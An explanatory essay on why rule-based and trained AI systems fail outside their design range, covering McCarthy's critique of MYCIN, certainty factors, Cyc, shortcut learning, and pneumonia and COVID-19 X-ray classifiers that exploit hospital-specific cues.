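# Why rule-based and trained AI systems fail outside the situations they were built for, and how people adapt

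## What it means for a system to be brittle

An AI system is brittle if it tends to fail on cases that its designers or training data did not cover, often without any sign that it is outside its range. These cases can look trivial to a person. For example, a program that identifies animals in photographs may get thousands of pictures right and then miss a cow because the cow is standing on a beach. Researchers complained about brittleness in the 1980s, when most systems followed handwritten rules, and they still do now that most systems are trained on examples.

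In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) called expert systems brittle, meaning that they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limitations. Expert systems are programs that apply rules written down from a human specialist's knowledge. McCarthy thought they were often very impressive within their own domains, and he attributed both faults to a lack of common sense.

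The two faults are easy to confuse, but they have different consequences and call for different measurements. When a country issues a new coin, one vending machine might reject it. That machine is useless until an engineer adjusts it, but the customer knows at once that something is wrong. Another machine might check only weight, accept a steel washer as the new coin and hand over the chocolate, and it could go on doing so until somebody noticed. MYCIN, the medical program that McCarthy used as his example, could behave in either way, depending on what the physician typed. Accuracy on new kinds of case bears on the first fault. Measuring the second requires checking how confident the system was when it was wrong, and whether it ever declined to answer.

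The meaning of McCarthy's "extend" has changed a little since 1984. Programmers extend an expert system by writing more rules, so his complaint was partly about labour. With a trained system, people mostly just use it on new cases, so the question becomes how well it generalises, meaning how well it performs on cases not used to build it. Brachman and Levesque (2021) have this newer sense in mind in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*. They call a system brittle when it produces no reasonable outcome, or no outcome at all, on challenges just beyond the boundary of its expertise. Unfortunately, this definition groups refusals to answer with unflagged errors, but "just beyond" usefully excludes unrelated tasks, such as driving for a chess program. They also say that the brittleness of expert systems "applies equally well" to systems trained on large amounts of data. They support this with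 published blunders but don't count how often either kind of system fails, so "equally" is best read loosely.

### Rules and examples

A builder who works with rules has to foresee the cases. The expert systems McCarthy discussed were usually built from production rules, each with a pattern to match and an action to take when it matches. The program keeps a database of facts about the current case, picks a rule, and compares the rule's pattern with those facts. If they match, it fills in the rule's variables and carries out the action, such as asking the user another question or printing a recommendation. If not, it tries another rule. For a fairly long time most experts expected a large enough set of explicit rules to reach human-level intelligence, according to *What is deep learning?* in the textbook Deep Learning with Python, and until the 1980s most AI textbooks did not mention learning.

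Expert systems failed on unusual cases partly because they lacked the knowledge that everybody has and nobody thinks to write down. Brachman and Levesque give the examples that someone who dies stays dead, and that you cannot pick a thing up unless you are near it. Specialists do not mention such facts when a programmer interviews them. People working on the Cyc project have spent decades writing this knowledge out by hand, and have accumulated millions of pieces of it. Brachman and Levesque doubt that any number of pieces would be enough, because a system also has to apply the right one at the right moment.

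The other way to build a system starts from examples. The builder collects cases with their correct answers, such as photographs labeled with the name of the animal in each, and chooses a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A neural network is a formula of this kind. A training procedure then changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the formula's errors on the examples. The builder doesn't have to explain what a cow looks like, which nobody can do very well. But nobody can tell from the parameters which cases the system can handle. In a rule-based system, someone can read through the rules and see that none covers a particular disease. An ordinary trained classifier has no such list, and it will return one of its labels for any image.

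### What a test score covers

People cannot directly inspect the range of a trained system, so they test it. The standard method is to split the available examples at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. This works only if new data resemble those examples, an assumption that is easy to forget. According to lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, a system's error on its training data does not, in general, reveal anything about its error on new data. In their example, an adversary creates the new data by taking the training data and reversing every answer. A program that had fitted the original data perfectly would then get every case wrong.

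So the training and test cases have to be related, and the usual assumption is that they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each case is a separate random draw from the same population. That population, with the frequencies of the different cases in it, is the training distribution. Splitting the data at random guarantees that the assumption holds for the test set, but not for the cases the system meets once it is in use. *Peril of Overfitting*, a lesson in Google's introductory course, puts the assumption under "fine print", along with advice to use a large test set and not to reuse it repeatedly.

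*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a good score as a guarantee about aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Because the guarantee is about aggregate performance, a system can fail every time on a kind of case that comes up once in a thousand, and its score will drop by only a tenth of a percentage point. The score by itself is also no evidence about cases from outside the training distribution.

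A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the cases a system meets in use. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured the effect of one in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They used pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, in the American Southwest. They trained a network to distinguish 15 classes of animal at ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those sites and on pictures from nine new sites. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. The region and the species were the same and the overall mix of animals was similar, so most of what had changed was the background. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the ratio between them rose slightly, from about 2.2 to 2.4.

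Test scores are still useful for comparing systems, but they don't show how far each system's accuracy will fall when the data shifts. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested a wide range of models on several shifts in image data and found a strong positive correlation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on the shifted data. The correlation was weaker for some shifts, including one in images of tissue samples, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that combining wrong labels in the training data with a misleading cue can break it.

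### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), an influential general account of why trained systems fail under a shift, focuses on misleading cues. It classifies the rules a network might use to turn an input into an answer by where they work. Some rules fit the training data but fail on a test set from the same distribution. These have overfitted, meaning they rely on accidents of the particular training examples. Of the rules that pass the test, only some keep working when conditions change. The rest rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but stops doing so elsewhere.

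A small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons illustrates brittleness. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned to use position. A person would have used shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position, and a test set with the same layout could not have shown which one the network was using.

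Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, state the idea formally. Write $L_{in}(f)$ for the expected loss of a solution $f$ on the training distribution, meaning the average penalty for its errors, and $L_{out}(f)$ for its expected loss on a shifted distribution. Let $f^*$ be the intended solution, which does well on both. Then $f_s$ is a shortcut solution if

$$L_{in}(f_s) \approx L_{in}(f^*) \quad \text{and} \quad L_{out}(f_s) \gg L_{out}(f^*).$$

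Without the comparison with $f^*$, any system that failed an impossible test, such as naming the animal in a picture of random dots, would count under this definition as having taken a shortcut.

In an invented example, a training set has 500 photographs of cows and 500 of dogs. Of the cows, 475 are on grass and 25 on a beach; of the dogs, 475 are on a beach and 25 on grass. A system could ignore the animal and answer "cow" whenever it finds grass, which would get 50 of the 1,000 photographs wrong. Another system could go by the animal's shape, work equally well on any background, and also get 50 wrong because some of the animals are half hidden. If new photographs came from a place where more of the cows were on beaches, the first system would make more mistakes and the second would not.

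| Photographs | Error of the grass rule | Error of the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| As in training: background fits the animal in 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 500 cows and 500 dogs, all on a beach | 50% | 5% |
| Backgrounds swapped: background fits the animal in 5% | 95% | 5% |

An ordinary test can measure only the first row, where the two rules tie. In the second row, the grass rule calls every cow a dog. The same numbers also explain the second fault McCarthy identified. Of the 500 beach photographs in the training set, 475 show dogs, so a system that follows the grass rule and reports its confidence will be 95% confident in the answer "dog" whenever it finds sand. That figure is exactly right on the training distribution, but on the all-beach photographs the system still reports 95% and is right half the time.

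Real systems do something similar. *OODBench* (2026), a test of models that handle both images and text, describes them as often making confident false predictions on data that differs from their training data. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports a related problem in language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text: misleading correlations in the training data undermine methods that use a model's confidence to detect its false statements.

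When two rules fit the training data equally well, as in the table, which one a model learns is partly luck. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different solutions with equally good test scores. They trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point, and found that models with matching scores behaved differently on specially designed tests, in applications from medical imaging to language. Had the shape rule missed 6% of the training photographs instead of 5%, there would have been no tie, and a procedure that minimises error would have favoured the grass rule. D'Amour and colleagues treat that as a separate kind of failure from underspecification. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink was informative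 in those images but unavailable when the classifier had to assess unmarked lesions.

The standard test catches overfitting, the more familiar problem, but Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* that it does not catch shortcuts. They trained a network on handwritten digits whose colour gave away the answer. Its accuracy was 0.999 on new digits coloured in the same way and 0.384 on ordinary ones. More data of the same kind does not help, since a larger sample of cows on grass still contains no cows anywhere else. The correlation need not be a coincidence either, since cows do live on grass. Machine-learning researchers often call such a correlation "spurious". According to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), they use the word in more than one sense, but when their concern is generalisation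 they typically mean a correlation that holds in the training data and fails on test data or under a distribution shift.

The well-known example of the cow on the beach rests on only three photographs, which Beery and colleagues ran through a commercial image tagger as an introductory illustration. The tagger labeled the cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one of the seaside pictures, the top five labels included "beach" and "water" but no animal, and for the other, the closest label was "mammal". Wen and colleagues cite this as a report that networks miss cows on beaches because they associate the label with the grass. That may well be true, but three pictures cannot establish it, and the camera-trap figures are better evidence.

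The definition of a shortcut is also loose. Every solution fails under some shift, such as reversing all the answers, so whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on which shifts one cares about. Geirhos and colleagues accept this and say that the intended solution depends on the observer. They argue that the networks do generalise, but in ways nobody wanted. Some, for example, label abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty. Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues relay a colleague's recollection of rats that appeared to tell colours apart in a maze until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

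The problem was first studied in image classifiers, but it also occurs in language models. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes language models that learned by trial and reward when to call outside tools, and came to associate particular tools with irrelevant cues. An expert system runs on hand-written rules and has no training distribution, so the formal definition of a shortcut does not apply to it, although McCarthy's two faults do.

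### General intelligence

People who write about brittleness often contrast it with general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve many kinds of new problem. A system can have more or less of this ability, and more for some kinds of problem than for others. General intelligence also differs from breadth of coverage, because a program with a million rules, or a network with a vast training set, may handle many familiar problems and still do badly on the first new one. Some tests, including the ARC-AGI series, therefore use tasks the solver has not seen. Researchers disagree about whether people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls human generality an illusion, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calls him "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*.

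## MYCIN: medical rules written by hand

MYCIN, McCarthy's example of a brittle program, advised doctors on antibiotics for bacterial infections of the blood and, later, for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A group at Stanford University built it in the 1970s and named it after the ending that many antibiotic names share. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter of the group's own account of the project, they first wanted a program that would check prescriptions and warn doctors about unsuitable antibiotics. They soon realised that the program would have to be an expert on antibiotics to do this, and that an expert program could also give advice.

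Doctors often have to treat these infections before the laboratory has identified the bacterium. MYCIN therefore had to infer the likely bacteria from incomplete evidence, then find a drug or combination of drugs that would work against them.

### From a goal to a question

MYCIN's medical knowledge was stored as production rules, which specialists supplied in English and programmers translated into code. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical rule. In plain words, if a bacterium is Gram-negative (it does not hold the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. The original system had 200 rules, which grew to almost 500 by 1978.

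A program can run rules like this forwards, starting from the known facts and drawing every conclusion that follows. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which starts from a goal and looks for the facts needed to reach it. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* follows one chain from the single goal rule that starts every consultation. If an organism in the patient requires therapy, the program lists the drugs that may work against it and chooses the best. Otherwise it reports that the patient needs no treatment.

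To apply the goal rule, MYCIN has to establish whether any organism requires therapy, so it retrieves the rules that can help establish this. One of them covers organisms associated with significant disease. To check whether this organism is significant, MYCIN retrieves the rules about significance. According to one of these, an organism found in a normally sterile part of the body, such as the blood, is probably significant. No rule can establish where a sample came from, so the program prompts the doctor for the site of the culture. For laboratory results, MYCIN prompts the doctor first and tries to infer them only if the doctor doesn't know. If it can't get a piece of information either way, it ignores the rule that requires it.

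This saves the doctor from answering hundreds of irrelevant questions. In van Melle's sample consultation, the patient is a 55-year-old man with a Gram-negative rod in his blood. After dozens of questions the program lists four likely bacteria and recommends gentamicin, which covers all four. The doctor can type "WHY" at any question to see the rule that prompted it, and type it again to see the goal behind that rule.

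Backward chaining also limits what MYCIN can take into account. The program starts from the goal rule and evaluates another rule only when that rule's conclusion bears on information the goal rule needs, directly or through other rules.

### Certainty factors

The 0.6 in the *Bacteroides* rule is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. A value of 1 means the conclusion is definitely true, −1 means it is definitely false, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence for and against it is balanced. Doctors could also attach certainties to their own answers.

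When MYCIN applies a rule, it multiplies the certainty of the least certain condition by the rule's own certainty factor. In Shortliffe's example, a rule with a factor of 0.8 has three conditions, with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The lowest is 0.6, so the conclusion gets a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If any condition has a certainty of 0.2 or less, the rule fails.

Often several rules support the same conclusion. MYCIN combines two positive factors with the formula

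$$CF = CF_1 + CF_2(1 - CF_1).$$

Suppose one rule supports *Bacteroides* with a certainty of 0.6 and another supports it with a certainty of 0.4. The first falls 0.4 short of complete certainty, and the second closes 40% of that gap, so the result is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never goes above 1.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, by the Stanford group, discusses several odd consequences of the formula. One is that the total rises quickly towards 1 even when each rule is weak. Ten rules of strength 0.1 give 0.65. That might be reasonable for ten separate pieces of evidence, but the formula gives the same total when all ten rules respond to the same symptom.

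Evidence against a conclusion caused more trouble. In the early version, eight or nine supporting rules might bring a hypothesis to 0.999, and then a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199. This was just under the 0.2 threshold, so the program would drop a hypothesis that nearly all the evidence favoured. Van Melle replaced the subtraction with a gentler formula for factors of opposite sign,

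$$CF = \frac{CF_1 + CF_2}{1 - \min(|CF_1|, |CF_2|)},$$

which gives 0.995 for the same case.

Certainty factors look like probabilities but are not, and a single number could combine how likely an infection was with how bad it would be to miss it. *Pseudomonas*, for example, is dangerous in burn patients and resists most common antibiotics, so the specialists gave this bacterium extra weight to make sure that the treatment would cover it. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later set out the model's theoretical and practical limits and recommended belief networks, a similar representation with a firm basis in probability theory. The flaws seem to have mattered little for MYCIN itself, partly because it only needed a group of leading candidates, not a single best diagnosis.

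A more important limitation for brittleness is that MYCIN's certainty factors measured support only for conclusions its rules allowed. MYCIN had no factor for the possibility that the patient's problem lay outside the rules, and improving the arithmetic would not have fixed this.

### The blinded evaluation

MYCIN did well at the job it was designed for. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1979, compared the program's prescriptions with those of doctors. An earlier evaluation of its advice on blood infections had been encouraging but hard to interpret, because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed among themselves about the right treatment.

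For the new study, a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten patients with meningitis from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to be difficult and include at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN received only the information in a written summary of each case. Five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries, with no time limit and any textbooks they liked. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

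Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, in random order and in a standard format. They didn't know who had written which, or that a computer program had written any of them. They first said what they would have prescribed, and then rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

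| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority of judges, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

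MYCIN scored 65%, and the faculty average was 55.5%. Scores were low partly because the specialists who judged the prescriptions disagreed a good deal among themselves. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, and so did four of the judges. The other four would have added a second drug, and they marked penicillin alone as unacceptable.

MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues report a statistical test that rejects the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good (p < 0.01). The student's score may account for much of that result, and they don't compare MYCIN with the faculty separately. The safe conclusion is that the program was about as good as the specialists on these ten cases. The hospital's own doctors also covered every treatable pathogen, but they did so partly by giving two or three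 drugs in six of the ten cases, when one or none would have been enough.

All ten patients had infectious meningitis, which the newer rules addressed. The cases were hard, but all were within the program's range, so the study could not have found the failures that interested McCarthy.

### Cholera, a new bacterium and a dead patient

If a doctor tells MYCIN that a patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy notes that this would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then. Cholera kills through fluid loss, so the urgent treatment is to replace the fluid.

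McCarthy begins his explanation with the program's ontology, his term for the set of things its variables can stand for. MYCIN's includes bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness, death, doctors or hospitals. Even the patient is hardly part of it, since the program collects facts about one patient at a time and never compares two. The rules therefore cannot express that the patient will die before the treatment is finished. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of his 1984 lecture, McCarthy says that MYCIN makes no prognosis. It matches a treatment to the information it has collected, and it cannot answer what will happen if the doctor gives penicillin. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of each treatment, but only their recommendations went into the program.

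The goal rule that Shortliffe describes makes the cholera answer almost inevitable. The rule lists drugs that may work against the organism and picks the best one. Water and salts do not kill bacteria, so they could never be on the list, however ill the patient was. Tetracycline was a sensible answer to the narrow question of which drug kills this bacterium.

MYCIN fails differently when a doctor enters a new bacterium. Investigators identified *Legionella*, the cause of Legionnaires' disease, only after the Stanford group had finished the program. According to McCarthy, MYCIN simply replies "unrecognized response" to new bacteria. Shortliffe explains that the program compares what the doctor typed with its list of bacteria, then looks for a synonym in its dictionary, and then tries to correct the spelling. If all of that fails, it displays a message that the answer was not recognised, shows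 some sample answers and asks again.

This is annoying, but at least the doctor can see that something is wrong. The outcome could be worse if the doctor gives up and types "UNKNOWN", because MYCIN accepts that answer and tries to infer the identity from its rules. *Legionella* is a Gram-negative rod that needs oxygen, and one of the rules Shortliffe prints assigns bacteria with those features to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family of *E. coli*, with a strength of 0.8. *Legionella* does not belong to that family. An honest answer could therefore lead MYCIN to misidentify the bacterium without any sign to the doctor that something was wrong. This is a prediction from the printed rules, since nobody seems to have recorded such a consultation.

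McCarthy adds a third case in a lecture abstract, *Expert Systems and Common Sense* (1986). If a user enters that the patient is dead, MYCIN again returns "unrecognized response". Death was not among the answers it could accept, for the same reason that death played no part in the cholera recommendation. The Stanford group mention that Babylonian scribes had also kept collections of if-then medical rules, catalogued by about 650 BC. MYCIN could not reach one of the conclusions on those tablets, that the patient "will die suddenly".

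The *Legionella* failure would have been easier to repair than the cholera one. The program already had a list of bacteria, a table of their laboratory features and a standard form for rules about them, so *Legionella* could have been added as one more bacterium. MYCIN's developers had extended it from blood infections to meningitis in much this way. Cholera would have required new kinds of entity to represent death and dehydration, and then rules connecting them to everything else. McCarthy's remark that expert systems are difficult to extend therefore fits cholera better than *Legionella*.

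It is less clear how much this mattered in practice. McCarthy admits that the physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea. Hospitals were not using MYCIN routinely. When he asked experts whether it would be all right to sell it to doctors, some thought it would, if somebody kept it up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near usable because it did not detect when it had reached its limits. McCarthy suspected that this second view came partly from programmers' habit of assuming that their users are idiots. In the discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the lecture, an audience member proposed that at least two of the program, the physician and the patient should have common sense. McCarthy replied that the physician was supposed to supply it, and that it was "not clear" whether MYCIN needed some too.

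### Facts that only work in one direction

McCarthy also doubted that production rules were a suitable form for common sense. His example is that when two objects collide, they often make a noise. A person can use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain a noise, or to explain why there wasn't one. It also helps in situations that look quite different. For example, a person can work out that if an intruder steps on the gravel, the dog will hear it and bark.

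In McCarthy's account, a production rule contains a fact only as part of a specific procedure, so every new use of the fact requires more programming. For example, the rule "if two objects have collided, conclude that there was a noise" lets a program predict a noise from a collision. Because the rule has to start from a known collision, the program needs a second rule to explain a noise, and a third to avoid collisions when carrying dishes past a sleeping baby.

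One of MYCIN's rules removes clindamycin, vancomycin and three other drugs from consideration if the patient has meningitis. The usual medical reason for such a rule is that a drug passes poorly from the blood into the fluid around the brain, but the rule contains only the list of drugs and the instruction to reject them. A doctor who knows the reason can apply it to a new drug, or reconsider when inflammation lets more of the drug through, but MYCIN can do neither. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a later analysis of programs of this type, argues that rules like this express underlying models of disease as procedures, and that only those models can justify the rules.

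McCarthy's claim needs a small qualification, because MYCIN did use its rules for more than one purpose. It could print them to explain its questions and search them to find the relevant ones. Both uses concerned only the program's own reasoning, so MYCIN could explain why it had asked about a culture but not why a patient was getting worse.

### Cyc and the missing facts

If programs fail because they lack facts that everybody knows, the natural remedy is to write those facts down. Douglas Lenat set out to do this in the Cyc project. He expected that programs with enough everyday knowledge could fall back on it when their specialised rules did not cover a situation. Cyc has millions of hand-written entries, and Brachman and Levesque call it the longest continuously running project in AI.

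The case for Cyc is stronger than its reputation might suggest. Even Brachman and Levesque, who doubt that facts are enough, call the attempt to collect them well justified. Cyc also avoids part of McCarthy's objection to production rules, because it relies on logic. A general inference program can use the statement that collisions make a noise to predict a noise after a collision or, if everything was quiet, to conclude that there was no collision, so nobody has to write a separate procedure for each inference.

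Ordinary logic also has trouble with everyday facts because they have exceptions. In a standard logical system, adding a new fact never removes an old conclusion, but people often withdraw conclusions when they learn something new. In McCarthy's example, you know he has a car, so you may decide to ask him for a ride. If you then hear that the car is being repaired, you change your mind, although he still has a car. He and others were developing forms of logic that allow this. Even McCarthy, who wanted facts in logical form, thought that a program would need more than a store of them.

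Brachman and Levesque define common sense as the ability to make effective use of ordinary, experiential knowledge in achieving ordinary, practical goals. The most important part of this definition is "make effective use", since a person who is told to use some common sense does not need to be reminded of a fact. In their view, much of daily life is routine, and people need common sense when something unusual interrupts it. A person then has to notice that the routine no longer fits, recall something relevant from past experience, and decide quickly whether it is good enough to act on or whether the problem needs more careful thought.

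They argue that systems built on collections of facts leave most of this to the user, who chooses the relevant statements, puts a question to the inference program and receives a conclusion, which may well be interesting. They say Lenat's own published demonstration, about *Romeo and Juliet*, works like this. The system draws the inference, but the user has already decided when to draw it and from which facts.

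If someone had added to MYCIN's knowledge base the facts that cholera causes severe fluid loss and that a person who loses too much fluid dies, the program would still have recommended tetracycline. Backward chaining retrieves only what bears on the current goal, every goal comes from the rule about finding a drug, and neither fact helps to find one. A programmer could add a rule that tells the doctor to replace fluids whenever the organism is cholera. That would be worth doing, but it would help only with cholera, and the programmer would have to notice the problem first.

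However, this argument is about how MYCIN chooses rules, and Cyc does not have to choose them in the same way. Brachman and Levesque's evidence against Cyc itself is that this line of work has not produced a robust system with common sense. That is a serious disappointment after so many years, but it does not show why. A supporter of Cyc could say that the collection is still too small, and Brachman and Levesque give no size at which it should have worked. They also have no rival system to compare it with, because they are proposing a new research programme. It would keep the knowledge Cyc has gathered and study how people learn such knowledge from experience and what brings the right piece to mind. A more direct test would be to give a system every fact it needs for some surprising case, mixed in with a million others, and see whether it uses the relevant ones without being told to.

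## A chest X-ray classifier moved to other hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested how well networks detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals. Unlike MYCIN, these networks had learned from examples. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had yet checked whether networks for reading X-rays worked outside the hospitals that supplied their training images.

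The researchers had 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. They started with a standard image network, already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai, or from both. Then they tested each version on patients whose images they had not used in training. They used the Indiana images only for testing.

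The measure of performance was the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The network gives every X-ray a score for pneumonia, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy would be a poor measure because a program that answered "no pneumonia" to every NIH image would be right almost 99% of the time, even though its AUC would be 0.5.

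| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, mixed | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at a single hospital each scored lower on X-rays from the other's hospital, by 0.055 and 0.085. Their drops in Indiana were not statistically significant, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH network's score in Indiana runs from 0.644 to 0.807.

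The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the mixed test images, but only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai ones. It can rank patients better across the mixed set than within either hospital because the mixed set also contains pairs with one patient from each hospital, and those pairs turn out to be easy to rank.

### Predicting pneumonia from the hospital

At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, and at NIH only 1.2% did. Imagine a classifier that ignores the lungs, gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and gives every NIH image the same low one. The two hospitals had 15,868 X-rays with pneumonia between them, of which 14,515 (91.5%) came from Mount Sinai. Of the 138,648 without pneumonia, 110,767 (79.9%) came from NIH. For a random pair, there are three possibilities:

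- The pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. This has probability 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731, and the classifier ranks the pair correctly.
- Both images are from the same hospital. This has probability 0.252, and the scores tie.
- The pneumonia case is from NIH and the other is from Mount Sinai. This has probability 0.017, and the ranking is wrong.

The AUC is therefore 0.731 + 0.252/2 = 0.857. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 on their test images, where the proportions were slightly different. That is well above the NIH network's 0.773 on the mixed images and practically the same as the Mount Sinai network's 0.862, although both networks used information from the lungs.

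A network can exploit this only if it can distinguish the hospitals. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.59%). One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

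The same thing can happen inside one hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network identified the correct department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a network trained only on a hospital's own patients may use differences between scanners to predict pneumonia.

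This shows that the pneumonia networks could have used the hospital as a cue, but not that they did. To test whether they did, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The second column below applies the calculation above to their percentages.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network's AUC, both hospitals mixed | Network's AUC, Indiana |
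|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing which hospital an X-ray came from did not help predict the disease, the network did equally well on X-rays from its training hospitals and from Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, the network's score rose on X-rays from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. The Indiana score may even have fallen, but there were so few cases that the confidence intervals overlap.

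This experiment is the best evidence in the study because it changed only the proportions, while the differences in performance between hospitals have several possible explanations. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels came from radiologists' written reports, and a Mount Sinai image counted as positive whenever the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility. Some of the drop in performance between NIH and Mount Sinai could therefore come from different criteria for labeling pneumonia.

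It also makes the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 look less alarming, because a good part of the 0.931 came from something other than detecting pneumonia. The 0.815 was also the highest of the three scores in Indiana, though again the intervals overlap.

### COVID-19 and an unfamiliar camera

Early in the pandemic, several groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one collection and negative images from another. A classifier can reach an AUC of 1 on such data by identifying only the source of each image. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated such a detector using negative images from the NIH and 408 positive images gathered from scientific publications and websites. It did very well on new images from the same collections but lost half of its predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of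 Spain, and simpler networks did no better.

DeGrave and colleagues then edited individual X-rays to find out what the network was using to make its predictions. In one pair, they swapped the left-or-right markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative one. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose about a million-fold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

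Zech and colleagues also warned that testing at another hospital may not reveal a shortcut that works at both. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to find the tube. It might score well at any hospital that uses tubes, but in an emergency department it could miss patients who have not been treated yet.

The obvious fix is to collect better data. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reported that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in a popular COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This result is encouraging,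 though sharpness and contrast are only two of the possible clues.

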